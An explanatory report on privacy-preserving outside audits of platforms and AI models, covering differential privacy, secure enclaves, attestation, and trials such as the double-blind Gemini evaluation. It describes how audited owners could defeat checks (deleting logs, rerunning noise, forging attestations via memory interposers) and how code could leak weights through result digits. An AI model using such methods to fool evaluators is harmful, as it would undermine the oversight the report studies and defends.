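Wagh and colleagues report that technology, finance and law made up two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of American jobs, while manual work was under-represented. They present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but the evidence seems weak. Office workers probably use LinkedIn more than builders do, so the figures might look much the same if LinkedIn showed posts in random order. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have had to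 compare the posts it ranked highest with the others it could have chosen, or compare two ranking methods.

They did compare rankings by Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if one item gets it all. LinkedIn's AI ranking scored 0.31 and its traditional ranking 0.28, each with a margin of 0.02, so the two were hard to tell apart. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, which summarises the initiative's technical report, gives the same result in plainer terms: the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations. LinkedIn's figure was 25%. However, OpenMined describes LinkedIn's distribution as more even across users, while Dailymotion's figure is about videos, so the two may not be comparable.

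The accounts also disagree about how Dailymotion protected its users. The UK government's entry describes queries to both platforms as differentially private. Wagh and colleagues say Dailymotion relied on manual approval instead, but also call its Gini coefficient differentially private. If Dailymotion did rely on manual approval, its users' privacy depended on a reviewer noticing any query that revealed too much.

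The trials still let outsiders choose their own questions and get answers from the production records of two large platforms without seeing any user's data, which had been very difficult before. Beers and Toner say this avoided the need for extensive legal review. But OpenMined was involved in most of the published accounts, and all four people who wrote the initiative's technical report later appear as OpenMined staff on Wagh's paper. An independent account of how the software performed would be useful.

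### When the mock data is too clean

The auditor's code can run on mock data that has the same format as the real data, but the mock data may also need similar statistical properties for the code to give a sensible answer.

When the LinkedIn researchers moved from mock data to real data, they found that the two differed. The mock data was smaller, and its values clustered around an average with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Wagh and colleagues say that the trial would have been impossible without mock data, but that its properties sometimes misled the researchers, who had to run a series of further queries to learn what the real data was like.

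Britain's Office for National Statistics had a similar experience with its survey of Covid infections. One of its models was producing errors, so it made a synthetic version of the survey that it could share with people not cleared to see the real one. It had designed the synthetic data to trigger the same errors, but the model ran on it without any. According to the United Nations guide, this helped analysts find the fault quickly, because they could look for features that existed only in the real data. That search required access to the real survey, which some of the analysts had, so an outside auditor would have needed the owner's help.

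Suppose each customer in the retailer's mock log has between one and five conversations, but a few real customers have had hundreds. An auditor who averages over conversations would mostly measure how the chatbot treats those few people. The code would run without errors and return a believable number. Averaging within each customer first could prevent this, but a careful auditor who has seen only the mock log might not think to do it.

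Owners could make better mock data. The Office for National Statistics is exploring a method that adds noise to the distribution of each variable and then generates invented records to match. With such data, the LinkedIn researchers would probably have seen the long tails. The data could still lack relationships between variables, such as whether people who write in one dialect tend to shop late at night, when the chatbot is busiest. Wagh and colleagues also allow an owner to use a few real records as mock data, which would be realistic but would expose the people in them.

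### Searching a private training set

Auditors can use the same workflow on training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents and let an outside evaluator search it with PySyft. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the aim was to find out whether the data would give a model knowledge of particular biological agents. Because this was a demonstration, the evaluator chose fairly harmless ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

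Most of the documents came from two existing datasets, one a large collection of web pages. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied a further private set with many references to the three agents. The evaluator searched for each name using a standard method that ranks a document highly if it uses the search term often and few other documents use it. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

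EleutherAI reports each search's precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that were returned). The search for "subtilis" scored 0.79 on both. For "influenza", precision was 0.21 and recall 0.57. For "RSV", precision was 0.11 and recall 0.60, so only about seven of the roughly 60 documents returned were relevant. Abbreviations such as RSV, which is also the usual short name of a translation of the Bible, are a problem for keyword searches.

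The evaluator wanted to know only whether a dataset contained any relevant documents, and a search with a recall of 0.57 can usually answer that if there are several. If a dataset contained five and the search had an independent 57% chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 1.5% of the time (0.43⁵). But the misses may not be independent. Many of the missed documents were pages about products and reagents, so the search might find nothing in a dataset whose only relevant documents were of that kind.

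Low precision also means that someone has to read the returned documents before answering yes, because most of them are irrelevant. Here only EleutherAI could do that. An owner with something to hide could report that every match was a false alarm. EleutherAI suggests that owners could release a small sample of documents for the evaluator to check, which would help if the owner did not choose the sample.

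The evaluator could calculate precision and recall only because the relevant documents were already known. They would not be known in a real audit, so EleutherAI recommends that evaluators test how well a search works on other data before sending it. EleutherAI also notes that the evaluator in the demonstration could not verify that the search had run as specified or on the promised data.

### TikTok's research environment

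TikTok runs a similar but permanent service for approved researchers, called the Virtual Compute Environment. According to TikTok's *Getting Started* guide, a researcher first queries a random sample of public data about videos, comments and users. The guide gives the daily limit as 5,000 records in one place and 100,000 in another. The researcher then submits a script, which runs on all of TikTok's public data inside a secure enclave. TikTok checks that the output contains only aggregates, such as averages or regression coefficients, and emails the researcher a link to the results.

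Because the sample consists of real records, it should give researchers a better idea of the full data than LinkedIn's mock data did. TikTok can offer real records because they are already public, but this also makes the service of little use for auditing TikTok's algorithm. The guide's list of searchable fields includes a video's hashtags, region and view count, but not which users the algorithm showed it to. A researcher could measure how popular a kind of video was, but not whether TikTok had promoted it to teenagers. The trials with LinkedIn and Dailymotion used the kind of private record that TikTok leaves out.

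*Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)*, a critique by the Slovak research institute KInIT, reports that approval to use the service can take weeks or months. Staff then review each script by hand, which takes days or weeks more, and give little explanation when they reject one. The sample covers only creators with at least 25,000 followers. TikTok says in its guide that it reviews only the results, but it also warns that it will reject scripts that request individual data.

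KInIT also complains that researchers get no error logs when a script fails. There may be a good reason, since an error message often includes the value that caused the error, and that value could be somebody's comment. But a researcher who can't see the data or the error has very little information for fixing the script. An owner could reduce the problem by reporting the line of code that failed and the type of error, without the value.

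### How approved answers can leak a record

TikTok and Dailymotion both relied on people to check for answers that revealed too much about an individual. A reviewer can spot a list of names or an average taken over one person, but will find it much harder to spot two answers that are harmless on their own and reveal something about a person when combined.

Suppose an auditor asks the retailer how many customers have mentioned a medical condition to the chatbot, and the answer is 4,812. The auditor then asks for the same count but leaves out anyone who bought a certain model of pushchair in Leeds on 3 March. Only one customer made that purchase. If the answer is now 4,811, the auditor knows that this customer has mentioned a medical condition. This is called a differencing attack.

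Each answer covers thousands of people, so a rule about minimum group sizes would allow both. An auditor could also carry out the attack unintentionally, for example by leaving out a few customers with faulty records and publishing the figures with and without them. The two questions could also come from different auditors who don't know about each other. A reviewer can't reliably rule out such attacks, because that would require comparing each new question with every earlier answer and with anything else an attacker might know.

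### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with this by making every answer slightly random. Let D and D′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in whether they include one particular person. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including any one person's records in the data can make a given answer at most e^ε times as likely. If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so the answer reveals little about whether the pushchair buyer is in the data or what she told the chatbot. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and a human reviewer could not promise that.

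The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its width depends on a scale, b:

b = Δ/ε.

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person could change the true answer. The formula works because the probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e each time the distance from the peak grows by b. Adding or removing one person moves the peak by at most Δ, so the likelihood of any particular answer changes by at most a factor of e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

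One customer can change a count of customers by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.1, the scale b is 10, and the standard deviation of the Laplace noise is √2 × b, or about 14. In the pushchair example, the two answers might now be 4,803 and 4,826, and someone comparing them would learn almost nothing about the customer.

The noise matters more for smaller groups. If 50,000 customers use the chatbot and the auditor wants the share who received a satisfactory answer, an error of 14 customers is a negligible 0.03 percentage points or so. For a group of 200 customers who write in Jamaican English, the same error is about 7 percentage points, and about one time in twenty the noise would move the group's result by more than 15 points. The auditor could not tell a real gap of 5 points between dialects from noise.

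This is awkward for audits of discrimination, which often concern small groups. The auditor could combine several months of logs to make the group larger, or ask the owner to accept a higher ε. With ε = 1, the noise in the group of 200 would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but including one person's records could make an answer up to 2.7 times as likely as it would be without them.

Averaging repeated answers to the same question reduces the error, but the privacy losses add up. The average of a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 would have an error of about 1.4 customers, but the total ε would be 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Owners therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε, and refuse further questions once the auditor has reached it. OpenDP says that LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets in its trial.

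An auditor with a budget of 1 could ask ten questions at ε = 0.1 or a single question at ε = 1, with a tenth of the noise, so it helps to work out the best question in advance. If the mock data is poor, the auditor may have to query the real data just to learn its shape, which uses up budget needed for the audit. If each customer belongs to only one dialect group, the auditor can ask for a count in every group using the budget for one question, because each customer affects at most one count.

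Both sides also have to agree on what they are protecting. If the auditor counts conversations rather than customers, and one customer may have had 40 of them, then Δ is 40 and the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 566. Setting Δ to 1 would protect a single conversation but not the customer. The same question applies to LinkedIn's data, where each row was a session and a frequent user would have had many. The usual solution is to cap the number of records each person contributes, but an auditor who chose the cap from clean mock data might discard most of the heaviest users' records.

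The Twitter trial tried a way to use up the privacy budget more slowly. Ordinary accounting assumes the worst-case privacy loss for everyone each time someone asks a question. OpenMined's system kept a separate budget for each person in the data, so a study of German politicians, for example, need not use up the budgets for Japanese ones. According to the United Nations guide, the system could track millions of these budgets, though only on synthetic data.

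Differential privacy protects individuals but not the company. If the chatbot gives a bad answer to one customer in five, removing any one customer barely changes that figure, so the noise will not hide it. The retailer may consider the figure a trade secret or just find it embarrassing. Even with a sensible privacy budget in place, an owner may therefore have reasons to refuse a question.

### What the owner still controls

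In this workflow, the owner reads all of the auditor's code before running it. This matters less with logs than with test prompts, because the retailer can't give last year's customers better answers. Seeing the code helps the retailer only if it can alter the records or refuse to run the code. Hiding the code from the owner would require further technology, such as a secure enclave.

Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment they knew of, the owner could reject any question, and they want legislation to require owners to answer important ones. A veto distorts the published record. If the retailer approves nine harmless questions and refuses the one about dialect, readers will see only nine reassuring audits. The auditor could publish a list of refused questions if the access agreement allowed it.

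The trials showed that an owner can answer questions about millions of users without exposing those users, which removes one common excuse for refusing outside oversight. But both platforms had volunteered and could have turned down any question, so the trials are a poor guide to how an owner would act if it expected a damaging answer. The UK government entry on OpenMined goes too far when it states that the trials showed privacy, security and intellectual property to be "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

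Altering the records may be the more serious problem, because the auditor might never know. Suppose 70% of the retailer's customers received satisfactory answers, but only 60% of those who write in Jamaican English did (120 of 200). If the retailer deletes 29 of that group's 80 unsatisfactory conversations before loading the log, the group's rate rises to 120 out of 171, just over 70%, closing the gap. In a log of 50,000 customers, 29 is fewer than one in a thousand, and even an auditor who knew the true total might not notice, since 29 is only about twice the standard deviation of the noise. The retailer could also leave the log alone and rerun the noise until the result was favorable.

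Beers and Toner expect future versions of the system to include ways of detecting deleted logs. If the retailer published a commitment to each day's log at the end of that day, it could not secretly delete anything later. It could still leave conversations out before publishing the commitment, but it would have to guess which ones an auditor might later ask about.

The auditor could test for that by posing as an ordinary customer and keeping the transcripts. Suppose five of the 80 unsatisfactory conversations were the auditor's. If the retailer deleted 29 of the 80 at random, it would have about a 90% chance of deleting at least one of the five. The retailer would have to commit to the log before the auditor submitted the code to look for them, because otherwise the retailer could read the code and put them back. It would also have to exempt the auditor's conversations from differential privacy,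 since the noise would hide whether five records were there.

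## Running the model and the test together in a secure enclave

The retailer could put the deleted conversations back only because it reads the auditor's code before running it. A secure enclave can hide the code and the questions from the retailer. Both sides send encrypted files to a computer that neither can see into, and the computer runs the test and releases only the result.

An enclave separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). For example, Google might run the machine and Intel might secure it, while the retailer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test.

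### How an enclave works

Trask and colleagues explain that when Intel or AMD makes a chip, it burns in secret numbers, which the chip uses to derive a private key. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret leaks, these checks are worthless.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

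Encrypted memory should stop the machine's operator from reading the auditor's questions, but it doesn't stop a program in the enclave from sending them to the retailer. So the auditor also needs to know which software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, with its private key, and the signed report is called the attestation.

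*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) says the recipient of an attestation report should check that its signature traces back to the chip maker's certificates and that its measurements match values the recipient already trusts. The recipient should also check that the report contains a nonce, a random number the recipient has just generated. Without a nonce, the retailer could run different software today and present last month's report from an enclave that ran the expected software.

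A matching measurement shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not what the program does. Reproducible builds solve this because the developer publishes the source code, and anyone who compiles it gets the same file and therefore the same hash. An auditor without the skills to do this can rely on others, because one honest person who compiles the code and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

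The software must also prevent anyone from getting in. An ordinary operating system may let an administrator log in remotely and change the program after the chip has signed the report. Enclaves therefore run modified systems with remote login, keyboard and screen turned off.

If every measurement matches, the auditor encrypts the questions with a key that the enclave created when it started and included in its report. The retailer runs the same checks before it sends the weights.

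Bicakci stresses that attestation shows only that the right software processed the right input, not that the model made a good decision. It also does not show whether the retailer doctored its log before encrypting it. If the retailer did, the enclave would compute the wrong figure and sign it. The auditor would still need the retailer's daily commitments, which the program in the enclave could compare with a hash of the log it received.

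### Whom the auditor still has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that could break the enclave's guarantees if it were faulty. Reproducible builds let outsiders inspect much of it, but not the processor's microcode or the firmware of its security processor, because Intel and AMD keep these closed.

Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable. The auditor already trusts the chip maker to vouch for the signature, and the signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine running old firmware can't produce a newer version's signature. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so the operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

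This is a good argument against deliberate sabotage by the operator, but it doesn't apply to flaws that every customer shares. In February, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the firmware behind TDX, its technology for protecting a whole virtual machine, and released updates. An auditor can refuse to use a machine with old firmware, but that only protects against flaws somebody has already found.

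Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which adds Nvidia to the list. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's version of the technology and found that its proprietary components and undocumented functions make its security claims hard for outsiders to verify.

According to Trask and colleagues, the main protection an enclave offers is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat a customer. That protection means little if they are the same company. Amazon's Nitro enclaves, for example, run on Amazon's hardware in Amazon's cloud, so an auditor who used them to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, would be trusting the company under audit at every level. Google DeepMind's trial had a milder version of this problem because Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

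Even with a genuine attestation, an auditor can be wrong about where the data is going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the encrypted connection that carries the data. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The weakness affects real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. It arises because attestation identifies the software a machine is running but not the machine's location.

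### Code that one side wants to hide

Enclaves work best when everyone can read the program. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and each send it their wealth as an encrypted number. The program outputs who is richer, deletes both numbers and shuts down.

In an AI audit, each side may also want to hide its code. The retailer's code for running the model reveals the model's architecture, and the auditor's scoring code reveals the auditor's methods. But hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. The retailer's code might send the test questions out over the network, and the auditor's might copy the model's weights.

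One defence is to run the model and the audit code in a sandbox, a restricted compartment inside the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attestable Audits* so that neither the model nor the code can interfere with the rest of the enclave or invalidate measurements the enclave has already made. If the model's architecture is public, the owner can put the code for running it in the open part of the software and keep only the weights secret.

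Trask and colleagues propose an allow-list of functions. They observe that all secret code consists of smaller functions, and that the smallest ones are not secret. A model's architecture may be valuable, but it consists of operations such as adding two tables of numbers, which anyone can find in an open library such as PyTorch. The owner can therefore show the auditor most of its code and redact the sensitive parts. The enclave checks that the redacted parts use only listed functions, none of which can send data anywhere. The auditor can redact its own code in the same way.

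Commercial models often run on proprietary code written for speed. In its trial, Google DeepMind judged that rewriting the model using only open functions would take too much engineering, and the auditor accepted code it could not fully check.

An allow-list also doesn't control what goes out in the result. The auditor's hidden code could encode some of the retailer's weights in the last decimal places of a score. The two sides can limit this by agreeing on the format beforehand. A score between 0.0 and 100.0 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry just under 10 bits, while a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights contains 32 billion bits. But far more could leak if the auditor wants to read the model's full answers.

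### Attestable Audits in three stages

Schnabl and colleagues designed a complete procedure around these ideas, which extends from before the audit to the answers that users later receive.

The first stage prepares the model. Enclaves may have too little memory for a large model, so the owner may need to quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave starts, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that includes the public key. The owner checks the attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. The enclave then decrypts the model, quantises it and returns the smaller version to the owner in encrypted form. It also publishes a signed record of both versions' hashes, so outsiders can confirm that the smaller version came from the original.

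The audit takes place in a fresh enclave. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces one aggregate result, R. It then signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the audit, publishes the statement in a public log, and shuts down.

In the last stage, the owner serves the model to users from another enclave. This enclave fetches the audit record, hashes the model the owner has loaded, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. A user's prompt arrives encrypted, and the reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A customer who wrote to the retailer in Jamaican English and got a useless answer could use this statement to show a regulator that the answer came from a model that had passed the dialect test.

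The procedure is weaker if the owner audits the quantised model but serves the full one. The record from the first stage shows that the quantised model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on ordinary processors (CPUs) without an enclave, and the unquantised model on a GPU.

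| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

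The paper's introduction reports that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as a CPU and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first ratio is right (5.80 ÷ 2.61 ≈ 2.2), but the second is wrong because it divides the cost of the ordinary four-core CPU, rather than the enclave, by that of the GPU (2.61 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 21.7). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12).

Very little of the extra cost came from the enclave's security features. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary CPU. It cost twice as much because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. Most of the remaining extra cost came from running a language model on a CPU, which is slow with or without an enclave.

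A small audit is affordable even at 48 times the cost. If the auditor asks the retailer's chatbot 400 questions and each answer is 100 tokens long, generating the answers would cost about $2.30 in the enclave, compared with 5 cents on the GPU, and would take around six hours instead of three and a half minutes. The third stage of the procedure is much less practical at this speed, because each customer would wait almost a minute for a reply.

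The lower scores may be a bigger problem for auditors than the price. The quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, against 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. Formatting probably caused some of the loss, since the enclave's score rises to 57.4% when answers the scoring software couldn't read are excluded. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are too close to separate, because they represent 12 and 13 replies to 500 prompts.

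An auditor looking for a gap of a few points between dialects could not ignore a change of this size. Quantisation might affect all customers equally, but it might reduce performance more for dialects that were rare in the training data. The auditor would then find a gap that customers of the full model never experienced. Testing the model customers use is safer, and for most commercial models this requires a GPU.

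### Enclaves with GPUs

Nvidia's H100 was one of the first GPUs to support this kind of protected computing. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% for it, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from their own trial. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished version of their system to have an overhead "as small as 5×" on such GPUs.

These estimates differ widely, and neither is based on measuring a complete audit. One comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the other from Schnabl's team, which had not yet built the GPU version. The difference hardly matters for the 400 questions, which would cost between about 5 and 25 cents. It would matter a great deal to a retailer answering millions of customers from an enclave, whose computing bill could rise by 5% or fivefold.

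The most capable models don't fit on one GPU. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 40 billion weights at 16 bits each, and that leaves no memory for the computation itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that protected computing did not yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support it.

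That limit has since eased. Intel's June documentation (2026) describes a service that can check a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together, and lists support for multiple H100s or newer B200s. Attestation doesn't measure speed, however. Multiple GPUs have to protect the data moving between them, which a single GPU doesn't have to do, so the 5% figure may not hold for a large cluster. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines with encrypted connections as their next step.

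### Attacks that need access to the machine

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves cheaply. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory.

A team including researchers at KU Leuven built the device for their attack, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. The attack worked against AMD's SEV and Intel's SGX, which is older than TDX. Intel (2025) acknowledged that it let the researchers read and change SGX-protected memory at will. WireTap, another attack on SGX, mainly let attackers read secrets, and The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of its equipment at about $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

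In October 2025, the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was around $170,000.

TEE.fail matters more for audits than its predecessors because it also defeats attestation on current machines. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report stating that any software they chose was running in a genuine enclave. By presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, they also ran AI workloads without protection while passing the checks. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

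The latest of these devices, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), costs even less, with $159 of parts, not counting design and assembly. The attacker needs control of the server's main software and one brief visit to install the device. On a fully updated Intel TDX system, the researchers read the memory of a protected virtual machine without leaving signs of tampering. They also got a malicious virtual machine through attestation by giving it the measurement of a trusted one. The device can also interfere with AMD's protected machines.

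*TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way current chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeats. DDRop exploits a related weakness in that the processor can't tell whether encrypted data is current or out of date.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, switching to weaker encryption allowed enclaves to grow from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte. Even the quantised Llama model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so auditing it requires the larger enclaves with weaker encryption. Intel has told the researchers that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors.

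The chip makers have mostly declined to take responsibility for defending against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. This is consistent with AMD's published design, but people use the chips for purposes that need much stronger guarantees. Trask and colleagues, for instance, write that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, but these experiments show that it could on Intel and AMD servers.

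### Attacks through software

Other attacks are harder to dismiss because they require no interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's technology. It lets whoever controls the server's software read and change protected memory or forge an attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control both the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the hypervisor, which runs its virtual machines. The server must also have an add-on device, such as a graphics card. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor.

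Skyfall, which a separate team published in the same week of November 2026, requires control of the hypervisor and can leak secrets such as a disk-encryption key. AMD did respond to both Skyfall and Mior, listing processor fixes dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the firmware with these fixes in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update, so an auditor using an AMD machine should ask whether the update has arrived.

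Some damage may be impossible to repair with an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD can fix the flaws that exposed the secret, but it can't change the secret itself, because it is burned into the chip.

The author of the audit software is also partly responsible for security. In April 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud provider could infer sensitive data from how a program in a TDX enclave uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that developers can prevent this by following Intel's security guidelines, but an auditor who only wants to score a chatbot's answers is unlikely to know those guidelines.

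### Choosing where to run the enclave

The risk from these attacks depends on who controls the server. If the retailer hosts the enclave in its own building, it has the physical access and software control that the attacks require. It could read the auditor's questions or sign a fabricated favorable result. The auditor would then have to rely on the retailer's honesty, much as with an ordinary API.

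A neutral cloud provider is a better host. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. To read the questions there, the retailer would need an accomplice on the provider's staff, which is much riskier for the retailer than logging API requests.

Guards don't help against a stolen attestation key, though. The retailer could buy a server, extract its key and use the key to vouch for an unprotected machine anywhere. An auditor who checked only the signature and the measurements would send the questions to that unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users also verify that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. Some blockchain companies that rely on enclaves are adopting such checks.

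Trask and colleagues say that the party that launches the enclave gains no power except the ability to turn it off, which is true if the hardware works as intended. Given the attacks, it would be sensible for the auditor to choose the provider and rent the machine, or at least have the provider confirm which processor is in use.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, which makes a result harder to forge but a leak more likely. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave, and the retailer has an independent 5% chance of being able to break each one. If the auditor accepts a result only when all three agree, the chance of a successful forgery falls to about 0.01% (0.05³). But the auditor's questions are now in three places, and the chance that at least one leaks them rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The true chance of forgery is probably higher,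 because Intel's and AMD's technologies share some weaknesses. An auditor worried mainly about a false score might accept the greater risk of a leak, but one with dangerous test questions should not.

A lasting solution would probably require new hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the secret keys if anyone tries to open it. With the memory inside, an attacker could not fit an interposer without triggering the wipe. They want the design to be open source so that outsiders could inspect the parts that chip makers now keep closed. The enclosures are still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

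## Trials of enclave evaluation between organisations

Even with secure hardware, two organisations have to agree on what to run in it. Each must approve code that the other wrote, and each has lawyers and security staff who may object. Two trials have tested whether organisations can manage this. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined rehearsed an evaluation with a public model and public questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models with questions the company could not see.

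### The 2024 rehearsal

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of confidential test material. The aim was to find out how two organisations would jointly approve an evaluation, so GPT-2's answers didn't matter.

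Each organisation ran an OpenMined server on its own machines. The server held the real file and a mock version that the other side could inspect. The enclave ran on a separate machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation.

A researcher studied the mock model and mock questions, then wrote the evaluation in Python. The submission included rules on what the code could take in, what it could release and when it could run. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave only after staff at both organisations had read and signed the code. The enclave ran the evaluation, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

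Beers and Toner identify two advances over the Dailymotion trial. The evaluator could put its own questions to the model instead of relying on the owner's records, and could keep those questions hidden. However, only the weights and the questions were secret. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the questions were in the enclave. That step should have taken less than 71 seconds, because the 71 seconds also include the transfer. "Under two hours" is consistent with this but very loose, so Beers and Toner may have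 been counting a longer session.

They also wrote that the largest models would need a lot of engineering, but that researchers had already dealt with the "foundational research challenges". Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who ran the trial, were less confident. They still had no way to hide a model's architecture from the researcher. They warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary details of the model, and called for research on the problem.

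### Testing Gemini with hidden questions

In the 2026 trial, both sides had real secrets. The first evaluator was AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a think tank that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Its prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. The industry consortium behind it describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

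AVERI used a selection of prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Using the reserve set was sensible because a prompt that had already gone through another company's API might have leaked before the trial.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context. The published technical account, *Double Blind Evals*, gives almost no other detail about Singapore's part. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

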